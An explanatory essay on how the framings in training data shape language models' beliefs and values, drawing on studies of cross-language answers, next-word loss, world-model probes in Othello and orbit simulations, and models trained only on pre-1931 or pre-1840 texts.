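# How the world-models and values of AI systems reflect the framings in their training data

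## What world-models, values and framings are in a language model

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to continue text by training on websites, books, news articles and forum posts, which people wrote for their own purposes. These texts contain facts about the world and present them in particular ways, putting some first and leaving others out. Researchers can study how much of that presentation carries over into what a model treats as true and what it favours by changing the question, the language or the training text and comparing the answers.

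In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models in twelve languages who invented the radio. In Russian, 85% of the answers named Alexander Popov, whom Russia honours each year on a national Radio Day, compared with 48% in the other eleven languages. The pattern recurred elsewhere in the study, which covered 21 disputed inventions and discoveries and nearly 76,000 answers. The models mentioned Bi Sheng, who printed with movable type four centuries before Gutenberg, more often when asked in Chinese than in other languages (98% against 79%). They also mentioned the Brazilian aviator Alberto Santos-Dumont more often when asked in Portuguese (81% against 66%). They mentioned the Wright brothers at nearly the same rate in English (99%) as in other languages (98%).

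A gap like Popov's could arise in several ways. A model might have learned different facts from Russian text than from English text. It might have learned the same facts but mention different ones depending on the language. Or it might write what a Russian speaker would typically write, regardless of what it represents internally about the history of radio. Guey and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, selective disclosure, in which the models contain all the rival claims but mention different ones in each language. Their radio figures fit this. Only 0.8% of the answers on radio presented one inventor as settled fact, so answers that left out Popov usually still mentioned some rivalry, such as the one between Guglielmo Marconi and Nikola Tesla.

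The study could not identify the cause. Controlling for the length of each inventor's Wikipedia article in the language of the question barely reduced the effect, and the study had no measurements of the training data. The models replied in the language of the question 99.2% of the time, so the experiment can't show whether the language changes what a model retrieves or only what it writes.

### Framing

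Framing is a way of presenting a subject through choice of words, emphasis, omission and implied judgement. Two texts can agree on the facts and still differ in framing. In a standard account from communication research, *Framing* (Entman, 1993), a writer selects some aspects of a situation and makes them salient, meaning easier to notice, understand or remember. This promotes a view of what the problem is, what caused it, who is at fault or what should happen next. Entman's example is American news coverage during the Cold War, which presented foreign civil wars as problems caused by communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors and recommended support for the other side.

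A reader, or a model in training, can pick up factual claims, emphases, omissions and judgements from a text. In the history of radio, "Popov demonstrated a receiver in 1895" is a checkable factual claim. An article that gives Popov its opening pages and Marconi a closing paragraph emphasises Popov, even if every sentence is accurate. Recounting Marconi's patents without mentioning Popov is an omission. Calling Popov the true father of radio, robbed of his due, is a judgement that historical records can't confirm or refute.

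Emphasis alone can change decisions, at least in people. Entman retells an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the safe option was described as saving 200 people, 72% preferred it to a gamble. When the same outcome was described as 400 deaths, 22% did.

Charged wording is fairly easy to spot. *Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection* (Sobhy, 2026) contrasts a French headline in which migrants "invade" with one in which they "arrive". But an outlet can also frame the news through the stories it keeps choosing to report. One far-right news aggregator, for example, gives four in five of its headlines to crime stories about identifiable social groups. Across 902,111 headlines from 25 French outlets, Sobhy found that outlets with distinctive wording also tended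 to choose distinctive stories, but each measure left nearly half of the variation in the other unexplained. Framing by selection is not visible in any single headline, which may be neutral and correct. Sobhy points out that even the full collection contains no trace of the events an outlet never covered. A model trained on such a collection can learn that certain people appear alongside crime, but the text does not show which events are missing.

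### How developers train a model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "To be or not to", for example, most of the probability should go to "be". The model writes by picking a token, adding it to the sequence and repeating. The choice is usually partly random, so researchers ask a model the same question several times.

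The computation runs through the layers of a neural network, and its result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Each token has its own list of numbers, called activations, which change from layer to layer as the network incorporates the context. Researchers can record these activations, and can also alter them and observe the effect on the output.

Training begins with pretraining. Developers run the model over a corpus, the body of text it learns from, and adjust its weights to raise the probability it gives to the actual next token. According to Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), such a corpus usually contains trillions of words. Many developers then add midtraining, a shorter stage of next-token prediction on selected text. The result is a base model, which continues a document plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or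 hold a conversation.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on example conversations, so that it learns to answer in the same way. Preference optimisation takes two answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the one that people or another model preferred. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, which are scored, often by a reward model trained to imitate human preferences. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

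*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports how much data each training stage used for a set of small models with 6.9 billion weights. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens of web text. Midtraining used another 50 billion, made up of longer documents, higher-quality text and some multiple-choice questions. Supervised fine-tuning then ran twice over 2.15 million conversations, about 4 billion tokens in all, and preference optimisation used 270,000 pairs of answers. The example conversations came to less than 1% of the text the model had already processed. Quantity is a poor guide to influence, though, since the later stages train the model's answers directly. The people who wrote the web text, the developers who filter it, and the people (or models) who write the examples and rank the replies therefore all help shape those answers.

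### World-models and value-like dispositions

A world-model is the internal structure that a model uses to predict and answer questions about how things are and how they change. Millière and Buckner require only that the structure mirror the relations among the things it represents and that the model's success depend on it. Their best example is a small network that learned only from transcripts of the board game Othello. Researchers could read the position of the pieces from its activations, and when they altered the activations to flip a piece, the network's next move changed to one that was legal on the altered board. Later work suggested that the same network relied on many local, sometimes conflicting rules rather than a single consistent scheme. If a world-model can be a patchwork of such rules, the parts that a language model learned from Russian sources need not agree with the parts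 it learned from English ones.

A value-like disposition is a stable tendency to favour some outcomes, actions or judgements over others. A model can have such a disposition whether or not it holds values as a person does. In practice, these dispositions are hard to separate from the world-model. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) imagine two assistants that are equally helpful and harmless, except that one treats human nature as good and the other treats it as selfish. When a user asks whether to give another chance to someone who behaved unfairly, one assistant may encourage forgiveness while the other advises caution, because they assume different things about human nature.

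### What it means to say that a model believes something

Philosophers disagree about whether it is legitimate to attribute beliefs to language models at all. Millière and Buckner's survey ranges from sceptics, who consider this a category error, to realists, who think that anyone who accepts that a model answers questions must also accept that it has the beliefs that answering requires.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues avoid the dispute by reading belief functionally. On this reading, a model believes something to the extent that treating it as a believer helps explain and predict its behaviour. If we say a model believes that credit for the radio is disputed, we predict that it will mention the dispute when a user asks for a school essay or a quiz, as well as when someone asks about it directly. Lopez-Sola and colleagues liken such states to what the philosopher David Chalmers calls quasi-beliefs,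 which can explain some of what beliefs explain, whether or not they are real beliefs.

This makes quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires easy to attribute. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, notes that ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that worked largely by turning its users' remarks back into questions, could count as quasi-desiring to know more about them. Congdon thinks philosophers will eventually have to settle whether a model has quasi-beliefs or actual ones. That may be right for a theory of mind, but the notion of quasi-belief seems to be enough for tracing the influence of training text, because the thing to explain is a pattern of answers.

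Attributing values to a model does require a pattern in its outputs, though. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat the stability of a model's outputs as the crucial issue for attributing goals, and they find the evidence suggestive but not decisive. Stability varies a good deal between models. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reports how eight models answered the same Swiss ballot questions in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, and a model from the French company Mistral did so on 50%. The Mistral model voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% of the time in Romansh, although it refused so many of the Romansh questions that the second figure is shaky. We can therefore speak of GPT-5.4's position on a Swiss vote and use it to predict the model's answers, but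 for the Mistral model we would often have to specify the language.

### Personas, and the objection that a model only plays a part

A persona is the character that a model takes on in its answers, such as the helpful assistant. To continue a speech, a novel or a quarrel on a forum, a model has to keep track of who is speaking and predict what that person would say next. Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that pretraining therefore teaches a model a wide range of characters, and that post-training narrows the range towards one of them, which they call the Assistant. In their formal version, each training example counts as evidence that shifts weight towards the characters that would have given the answer it contains and away from the others. The human origin of these characters sometimes shows. When someone asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans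 crave sugar, it referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies".

One objection to the functional reading comes from role-play. If a model plays Aristotle and denies that the Earth orbits the Sun, nobody concludes that the model believes this. Its everyday answers may likewise express the opinions of a character it plays, the Assistant, rather than what the model itself represents as true.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this on Meta's openly available Llama 3.3 70B with 15 historical personas. For each persona, they collected false statements that a person of the time would have accepted, such as, for Darwin, the claim that a luminiferous ether transmits light. They then applied a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones, to the model's activations. On their scale, the average false statement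 scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers made the model adopt the persona's identity 98% of the time, but shifted the scores of the persona's false beliefs by only 0.05. When challenged, the model stood by those beliefs in 14% of cases. More thorough character training, which also used the model's in-character descriptions of itself, shifted the scores by 0.12 and raised the rate at which the model stood by the beliefs to 62%.

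The objection therefore has force against shallow role-play but less against deeper training. How much less depends on the probe, which Sturgeon and colleagues concede may respond to how likely a statement is to appear in text rather than to what the model believes.

A model playing a character also keeps some of its own tendencies. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) put models into story worlds as characters and compared each decision with the same model's decision without the persona. In three-quarters of the choices, the model's default was already something the character would accept. When they differed, the model was more cautious than the character. This caution looks like a value-like disposition that persists when the role changes, though the default may itself be a persona, the Assistant.

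Marks and colleagues do not claim that personas explain everything a model does. Lopez-Sola and colleagues go further, treating a persona as one part of a larger set of assumptions about the world. Post-training can also change these assumptions. In their survey, the post-trained Llama 3.1 70B rated the world as less good and less safe than its base model did.

Three questions remain for experiments to answer. The first is how framings get into a model, whether from the corpus or from the people who write and rank its training examples. The second is how to detect them, since an omission leaves no sentence to point at and what a persona says may differ from what the model represents as true. The third is how far to trust the detection when the tools were trained on the same text. This last problem already affects the studies of inventors and headlines, which both used language models to label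 the material. Guey and colleagues had two models code the answers and have not yet checked the coding against human readers. Sobhy used three models with overlapping training data and had human readers check a sample of 499 headlines. The readers confirmed only 42% of those that the models had marked as threat framing.

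## What next-word prediction makes a model learn

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights to lower the cross-entropy loss. This loss determines what an ideal model would learn from a corpus, and its formula contains no term for truth or balance. For simplicity, the examples below treat each word as one token.

### The loss and its minimum

Let c be the context, the text so far, and let q(w | c) be the probability that the model gives to w as the next word. If w does come next, the loss is −ln q(w | c), measured in nats. The loss is 0 if the model gave w a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

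Now take every place in the corpus where the context c occurs, and let p(w | c) be the fraction of those places where w comes next. The average loss over them, summing over all words, is

−Σ p(w | c) ln q(w | c)

Writing p and q for short, we can split this into two parts:

−Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q)

The first part is the entropy of the corpus at this point. It measures how unpredictable the next word is, and the model can't change it. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the corpus's proportions. It can't be negative. Since ln x is never more than x − 1, the sum Σ p ln(q/p), which is the negative of the divergence, is never more than Σ (q − p), and that is at most 0 because each set of probabilities adds up to 1. The divergence is 0 only when q equals p for every word.

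The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the training data. If 70% of the passages that date a certain battle give the same wrong year, the model with the lowest loss assigns that year a probability of 0.7.

### An example with two names for 1857

In 1857, Indian soldiers in the British East India Company's army rebelled, and the revolt spread across northern India. "Mutiny" presents these events as soldiers disobeying lawful command, while "uprising" suggests a population resisting its rulers. A hypothetical corpus has 1,000 passages that name the events, of which 700 use "mutiny" and 300 use "uprising".

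A model that matches these proportions has an average loss of −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or 0.611 nats. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has a higher loss, 0.693, even though an even split may seem fairer. An overconfident model that gives "mutiny" a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 1.389, because its loss is 4.6 nats on each of the 300 passages that use "uprising".

Suppose now that 800 of the passages come from British sources and 200 from Indian sources, and that "mutiny" appears in 680 of the British passages and 20 of the Indian ones. The totals are the same as before. But if a model can infer the source from the rest of the passage, perhaps from the spelling of place names or from whose deaths are described, it can give "mutiny" a probability of 0.85 in British passages and 0.10 in Indian ones. Its loss is then 0.423 on the British passages and 0.325 on the Indian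 ones, for an average of 0.403 over all 1,000.

Training therefore rewards a model for learning both framings and when writers use each. The language of a question is one possible clue to the source, which would fit the finding that models name Popov more often when asked in Russian.

When the clues are inconclusive, the best prediction is an average of the sources' proportions, weighted by how probable each source is. With no clues, the probability of "mutiny" is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.10, which is again 0.7. If the clues make the two sources equally likely, it is 0.475.

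Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, observed this kind of inference inside small networks. They trained a network on transcripts from two versions of Othello. In one version, a move flips all the captured discs, and in the other it flips only the outermost two. Many openings are legal in both versions but lead to different boards, so the network has to estimate how likely each game is. From the fifth of its eight layers onwards, a probe could read the probability of each game from the activations with about 90% accuracy. The network represented the board in largely the same way for both games, with differences mainly on squares where the two sets of rules were likely to give different results.

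Chawla and colleagues then altered the activations that carried the identity of the game. Before the change, moves legal only in the standard game received 48% of the probability that the network gave to moves legal in just one version. Pushing the activations in one direction raised that share to 68%, and pushing them in the other lowered it to 1%. This is good evidence that the network uses its inference about the source to predict moves.

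However, the network did not always represent both possible boards. In a third version of the game, which removes captured discs, transcripts that could also come from standard Othello are extremely rare after the first dozen moves. On such transcripts, the network settled on standard Othello early. A probe for the rival board was right on only 67% of squares, compared with 99% for the standard board. If language models behave similarly, a prompt that sounds strongly British might weaken the model's representation of the Indian account and also make the word "uprising" less likely. The experiment used only equal mixtures of two games, so this is an extrapolation.

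Developers can also label the sources directly. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), researchers put each document's web address in front of its text. The labels helped mainly by grouping documents from the same source. After training, adding a suitable address to a prompt steered the model's behaviour. But models can come to rely on the labels. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that models trained with them became worse at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short context.

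### From 70% of the corpus to 100% of the output

A model that has learned the proportions perfectly still has to produce one word at a time. If it always picks the most likely word, it will answer a neutral prompt about 1857 with "mutiny" every time, even though the corpus uses that word only 70% of the time.

Sampling directly from the model's probabilities would preserve the proportions, but many systems sample from a sharpened distribution. They raise each probability to the power 1/T, where T is a setting called the temperature, and rescale the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the 0.7 probability of "mutiny" becomes 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84.

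Less common wordings can still disappear from a model's output when the model infers the source of a prompt. A model that always picks the most likely word will write "mutiny" after a British-sounding prompt and "uprising" after an Indian-sounding one. The 120 British passages that used "uprising" and the 20 Indian passages that used "mutiny" then have no visible effect on the output, although the model learned from them. The output therefore makes each side look more uniform than it does in the sources.

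### Whether training favours the truth anyway

The derivation describes a model that matches the corpus perfectly, which no real model does. Most long contexts occur only once, so a model has to generalise from similar ones. It might generalise more easily from true statements than from false ones, because true statements tend to be consistent with one another and false ones need not be.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this with 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared in the corpus once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. Krestnikov measured the probability that the model assigned to the correct solution, as a share of the total probability it assigned to that solution and every incorrect solution the error-generating procedure could have produced. A model that only reproduced the corpus's frequencies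 would score 50%.

When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights favoured the correct solution in 59% of pairs, though smaller models showed no preference for it. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the figure was 49%. The contrast persisted in models with up to 3 billion weights, which favoured the correct solution in 55–57% of pairs against random errors and 49–51% against the consistent rule. When solutions following a consistent false rule outnumbered correct ones by four to one, the model favoured the false solution in 90% of pairs.

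Krestnikov also altered Wikipedia paragraphs by a fixed scheme that changed every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text favoured the original paragraph in only 46–49% of comparisons.

The one exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the rest of the working correct, which did lose some probability to the correct answer. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. The models were also small and trained on narrow material, whereas a false claim on the web often conflicts with many other texts. The experiments still matter for framing because an established tradition of writing history is much more like a consistent rule than a random slip. Next-word prediction may partly filter out scattered mistakes, but these experiments give little reason to expect it to filter out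 a coherent one-sided account.

### Good predictions and bad physics

Even a model trained on an error-free corpus might not learn a correct world-model, since it could predict well using shortcuts. Similarly, Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets by fitting ellipses to their orbits, decades before Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a force that also governs falling objects and tides.

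*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang et al., 2025) introduces a test for this difference called the inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to extrapolate from limited data in one way rather than another. The researchers first specify a world-model to test for, which assigns a state to every input. In Othello, for example, the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board. They then generate many small datasets in which the answer depends only on the state, fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each, and look at how each copy answers new inputs.

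If the model extrapolates from the state, it should give the same answer for two inputs with the same state and, across many datasets, often give different answers for two inputs with different states. The probe scores each tendency separately, because a model that gave the same answer for every input would score perfectly on the first and fail the second. For continuous states, such as the positions and speeds of planets, the probe compares how the model extrapolates with how an "oracle", a predictor with direct access to the true state, does.

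For the planetary experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting stars. They turned the positions into tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins, then trained a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with 109 million weights to predict the next token. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions in solar systems outside its training data. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet hadn't moved.

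The inductive bias probe gave a very different result. After fine-tuning on small datasets based on the Newtonian state (masses, relative positions and relative velocities), the model often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar ones.

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of gravity and searched for a formula that described its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search instead returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which depended only on m₁, one of the two masses, and not on distance. The same search, applied to an oracle's predictions, recovered Newton's law all five times.

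Their Othello experiments suggest how a model can predict well without learning the expected world-model. Two different boards can allow exactly the same legal moves, and the networks were less likely to distinguish such boards than boards with different legal moves. Training a model to predict the next move rewards only the distinctions that affect that move. By analogy, if two accounts of an event would lead writers to use nearly the same words, training does little to make a language model distinguish them.

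The Othello scores are harder to interpret. The pretrained transformer scored 0.70 for treating equal boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, while an untrained network of the same design scored 0.71 and 0.84. After fine-tuning, however, the pretrained transformer judged which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for the untrained one. Pretraining had evidently taught it something useful about the board that the two scores did not capture. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) supports this. A linear probe on the activations of a similar Othello network identified each square as "mine", "theirs" or "empty" with 99% accuracy, far better than is possible by tracking only where discs were placed and not which were flipped.

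Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three leading language models of 2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's trajectory and the strength of gravity at 10 of its 450 points, with no explanation of what the numbers measured, and had to predict the strength at the other 440. Most of the results were poor. Newton's law of gravitation surely appeared many times in the models' training text, but that did not ensure that they would apply it to unlabelled data. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models may well do better.

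### The replies to the orbit experiment

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the model received its data. The network starts with a random list of numbers for each of the 7,000 bins, so it has to learn the geometry of space from the sequences, including that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. When they examined the original trained network, the best linear readout of position from these lists accounted for only 86% of the variation. Points on a circle appeared in that readout as four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate positions, a network can hardly calculate the distance on which gravity depends.

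They made three changes in their own, simplified version of the experiment:

- They gave the network continuous coordinates instead of bins, so that nearby positions had similar inputs from the start.
- They added random noise to the past positions during training. Without it, small errors accumulated when the network predicted from its own predictions, and planets fell into the sun or flew off. With it, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins.
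- They shortened the context to two positions. Two successive positions give a planet's location and approximate velocity, which is all that Newtonian mechanics needs to compute the next one.

The first two changes alone produced a Keplerian model. With a context of 100 positions, linear probes on the activations recovered the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 (1 is perfect) and the gravitational force with an R² of about 0.9. With a context of two positions, the pattern reversed, with about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

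The Keplerian networks also predicted better, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for prediction alone therefore favoured the model with less of the underlying physics. The researchers got the Newtonian model by withholding information that would have improved the forecasts.

This reply does not fully overturn the original result. Liu and colleagues kept the star's mass fixed, so the force depended only on the planet's position. In the original study, the stars' masses varied tenfold. Liu and colleagues also relied on linear probes, which show that a quantity is readable from the activations but not that the network would use it in a new task.

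Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that this test can destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal, because fine-tuning changes the network's weights. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and added only a linear readout of the force. The readout's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the true force in unfamiliar conditions. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. The fine-tuning data contained only stars of a single mass, and the network lost some of its information about speed and distance while adapting to them.

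Fine-tuning can also overstate what a network had already learned. In a simulation of supernovae, the networks predicted badly and the linear readout found almost nothing, but fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71 by teaching the network the answer.

Internò and colleagues make a strong case that Vafa's failed force laws do not prove that the original network lacked physics. But the formula they recovered is only partly Newtonian. It has a 1/r² term, where r is the distance, plus a leftover function of distance and the star's mass, instead of a product of masses divided by r². And if a world-model is a structure that a model uses, a successful readout is not enough to show that the network has one. The network appears to have contained much of the information needed for Newton's law, but not to have relied on that information when it learned a new task.

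Later work suggests that developers can improve these models without giving up next-token prediction. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the binned coordinates but also trained the network to report each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. The average squared error of its forecasts fell from 1.08 to 0.14, though results varied widely between training runs. Building the bodies' relative positions and motions into a related network improved its forecasts but made angular momentum drift more.

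### Which errors come from the text

A simulator generated every position in the orbit data from Newton's laws, so the data contained no human framing. The strange force laws therefore can't come from bias in the data. They came from an objective that rewards any method of predicting the next position, from design choices such as bins and long contexts, and perhaps from the fine-tuning used to test the network. Design choices also affect what networks learn from Othello. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026), researchers trained a network "myopically", so that its computation at each move served only to predict the very next move. It represented the board much worse than a normally trained network did.

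The preference for "mutiny", by contrast, comes from the corpus. Even a perfect learner would acquire it, and a better architecture would only reproduce it more accurately. To change it, developers would have to alter the training text, train the model further or change how its output words are selected. The jump from 70% to 100% comes from the selection method alone, and sampling at the original probabilities would remove it without retraining.

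If a perfect predictor of the same corpus would make the same error as the model, the error comes from the text and from an objective that rewards only matching it. Otherwise, it comes from how the model learned or how it produces its answers. With real language models, we can rarely tell which from the output alone. A model that attributes the Indian rebellion of 1857 to religious grievances in one answer and to land taxes in another may have learned two traditions of history writing, or it may be relying on a patchwork of shortcuts, as the orbit network did. Researchers can separate these explanations by keeping the architecture fixed and changing the text, for example by training a model only on documents written before a certain date.

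## Models trained only on old texts

A vintage language model is trained only on text written before a chosen historical date. Its developers can train a second model of the same design on modern text and compare the two. This comparison is the most direct test available of how training text affects a model.

### talkie and its modern twin

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a vintage model with 13 billion weights that they trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They chose the date because US copyright had expired on works up to the end of 1930. They also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, a collection of web pages, using the same architecture and amount of computation.

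The twins performed similarly on tests of language understanding and numeracy, but talkie did worse on tests of knowledge. Removing questions about things nobody could have known in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect the rest comes from the mix of subjects in old print and from errors made by the software that transcribed it. In their experiments, models learned only 30% as efficiently from conventional machine transcriptions as from human transcriptions of the same texts, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. The twins' training texts therefore differ in subject matter and quality as well as date.

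To see where talkie's knowledge ends, Levine and colleagues tested it on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the "On This Day" feature of The New York Times. They measured how poorly the model predicted each description by dividing its total loss by the description's length, in bits per byte (roughly, per letter). This figure rose for events after 1930, most clearly for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines. The base version of talkie averaged 1.14 bits per byte on events before its cutoff and 1.61 on later ones, while a modern Llama model showed no comparable rise after 1930.

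Some of this surprise comes from unfamiliar words rather than unfamiliar events. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained models on Polish text from 1800 to 1918 and measured their surprise at later terms. The Polish for "Second World War" scored only 0.73 bits per byte, because each of its words was ordinary in 1900. NKWD, the Polish abbreviation for Stalin's secret police, scored 8.17.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 866 questions based on 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930, comes closer to testing framing. Most of the harder questions specify whose view the answer should reflect. One asks how central the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, according to Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922. Basu gave the credit to Indians, who had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote his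 minute on education. One wrong answer comes from an 1882 colonial government report that credits Macaulay's advocacy.

On questions of this type, talkie gave the highest probability to the authentic answer 24.9% of the time, and its modern twin did so 13.6% of the time. On fill-in-the-blank questions, the figures were 39.5% and 18.2%. Changing the corpus clearly moved the model towards the way people wrote at the time. However, modern language models wrote many of the wrong answers, so talkie may have gained part of its lead by recognising period prose. It still missed three-quarters of the questions that depend on a point of view. Basu and the colonial report both predate 1931, so the cutoff date doesn't favour one view over the other.

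### What 2.7% more text changed

Other vintage models have earlier or multiple cutoffs. Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights trained on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913. They also describe Ranke-4B, a family of models that economic historians trained on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Such a family would let researchers compare models with cutoffs before and after a world war.

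In the cleanest experiment so far, *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) trained a model with 983 million weights on 12,262 Chinese-language books composed before 1840. For a controlled comparison, it also trained smaller models of identical design, one on the same corpus and another on that corpus plus 34.3 million characters of later material, an addition of 2.7%. More than half of the added text was court records from the reigns after 1820.

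Liu tested both models on two year-by-year histories that were not in the training data. Later historians had compiled both histories, one printed in 1873 and the other written between 1914 and 1927. For every decade from the 1360s to the 1810s, the two models' surprise levels were within 2% of each other. In the 1820s, where the added records begin, surprise was 7% higher for the model trained without them, and from the 1840s onwards it was 10–20% higher.

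A second test was possible because a packing error had left the records of two reigns, covering 1821 to 1861, out of an earlier version of the larger corpus. Events from the 1820s to the 1850s were 5–10% more surprising to the model trained on that version, and the difference was at most 3% in every other decade.

These results link a change in the model to particular documents, which the comparison between talkie and its twin can't do. They also show that a cutoff date can overstate how far a model's coverage extends. The official chronicle of the reign that began in 1821 was not compiled until 1856, so a corpus that stops at 1840 contains little about the preceding twenty years. Liu puts the real limit nearer to 1820. The measure depends heavily on how much of the test histories' source material a model has already seen, and it doesn't show which side of a dispute the model would take.

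### Moral and social attitudes

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, compared talkie's moral judgements with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They chose twelve questions from old opinion surveys, eight that Gallup first asked between 1936 and 1969 and four from the US General Social Survey, which has run since 1972. The questions covered:

- paid work for married women, and women in high political office
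- contraception, abortion and euthanasia
- sex before marriage, interracial marriage, same-sex relations and the employment of an openly gay teacher
- the death penalty, the physical punishment of children and police permits for buying guns

The researchers turned each question into an unfinished sentence, had each model complete it with a one-word judgement and then asked for a reason. They sampled each model 25 times per item and favoured its most frequent position. The two models gave opposing answers on ten of the twelve items. On interracial marriage, for example, talkie answered "unsuccessful" and gave the reason that "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

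Ten out of twelve probably overstates how much the models differ in general. Yakura and colleagues picked contested moral questions, and they drew the General Social Survey items from those on which American opinion had moved furthest. GPT-5.5 also declined to take a side in 94 of 300 initial answers, so the researchers made it choose between a positive and a negative verdict. GPT-5.5 differs from talkie in size and post-training as well as in its corpus, so the experiment doesn't show that old text alone caused the disagreement. Yakura and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison with talkie's twin instead.

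They also checked talkie's verdicts against the earliest available polls for the eight Gallup questions. The model agreed with the majority on five, one more than guessing would get on average. Gallup only began polling in 1935, and some of these questions date from the 1960s, so the comparison can't show whether talkie reflects opinion in 1930.

When prompted with a period phrase meaning "The Jewish question in Galicia", Kocur's Polish model with 107 million weights produced a hostile stereotype of the time, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office. The model with 349 million weights wrote in the style of a demographic study, with made-up figures. It put the number of foreign Jews in one province at 700,000 and, three lines later, the province's total Jewish population at only 82,000.

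Kocur notes that the prompt for these samples named the topic, so they show that the models can reproduce antisemitic writing, not that they do so often. To estimate how often, Kocur gave the larger model 2,577 openings that mentioned no national, ethnic or religious group. The model mentioned one in 320 of its continuations (12.4%). Kocur read 32 of these and judged three to be prejudiced. Extrapolated, that would be about 1% of all the continuations, but three cases are far too few for a reliable rate. Five modern language models that applied the same written criterion to nearly the same set gave rates from 6.3% to 39.9%, so Kocur relied on the hand count.

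### From a library to an era

People may treat a vintage model's answers as the opinions of its time, and participants in the Time Machine study appear to have done so. Yakura and colleagues had 240 people in the US and Britain predict the moral verdicts of either talkie or GPT-5.5 and chat with the model. Before and after, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much people 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who used talkie, compared with a fall from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who used GPT-5.5.

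The researchers warn against this inference. They describe talkie as an extension of what people wrote and preserved, since people were not equally able to write, publish and preserve texts.

TypewriterLM shows how selective a corpus of an era's texts can be. Books from Harvard Library's collections supplied 97.68% of its training text, and Luo and colleagues discarded any book that scored 92 or lower for transcription quality. Almost all of the training text therefore had to be printed, acquired by the library, kept, scanned and legible to software. Records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, are closer to everyday speech but make up only 0.07% of the corpus.

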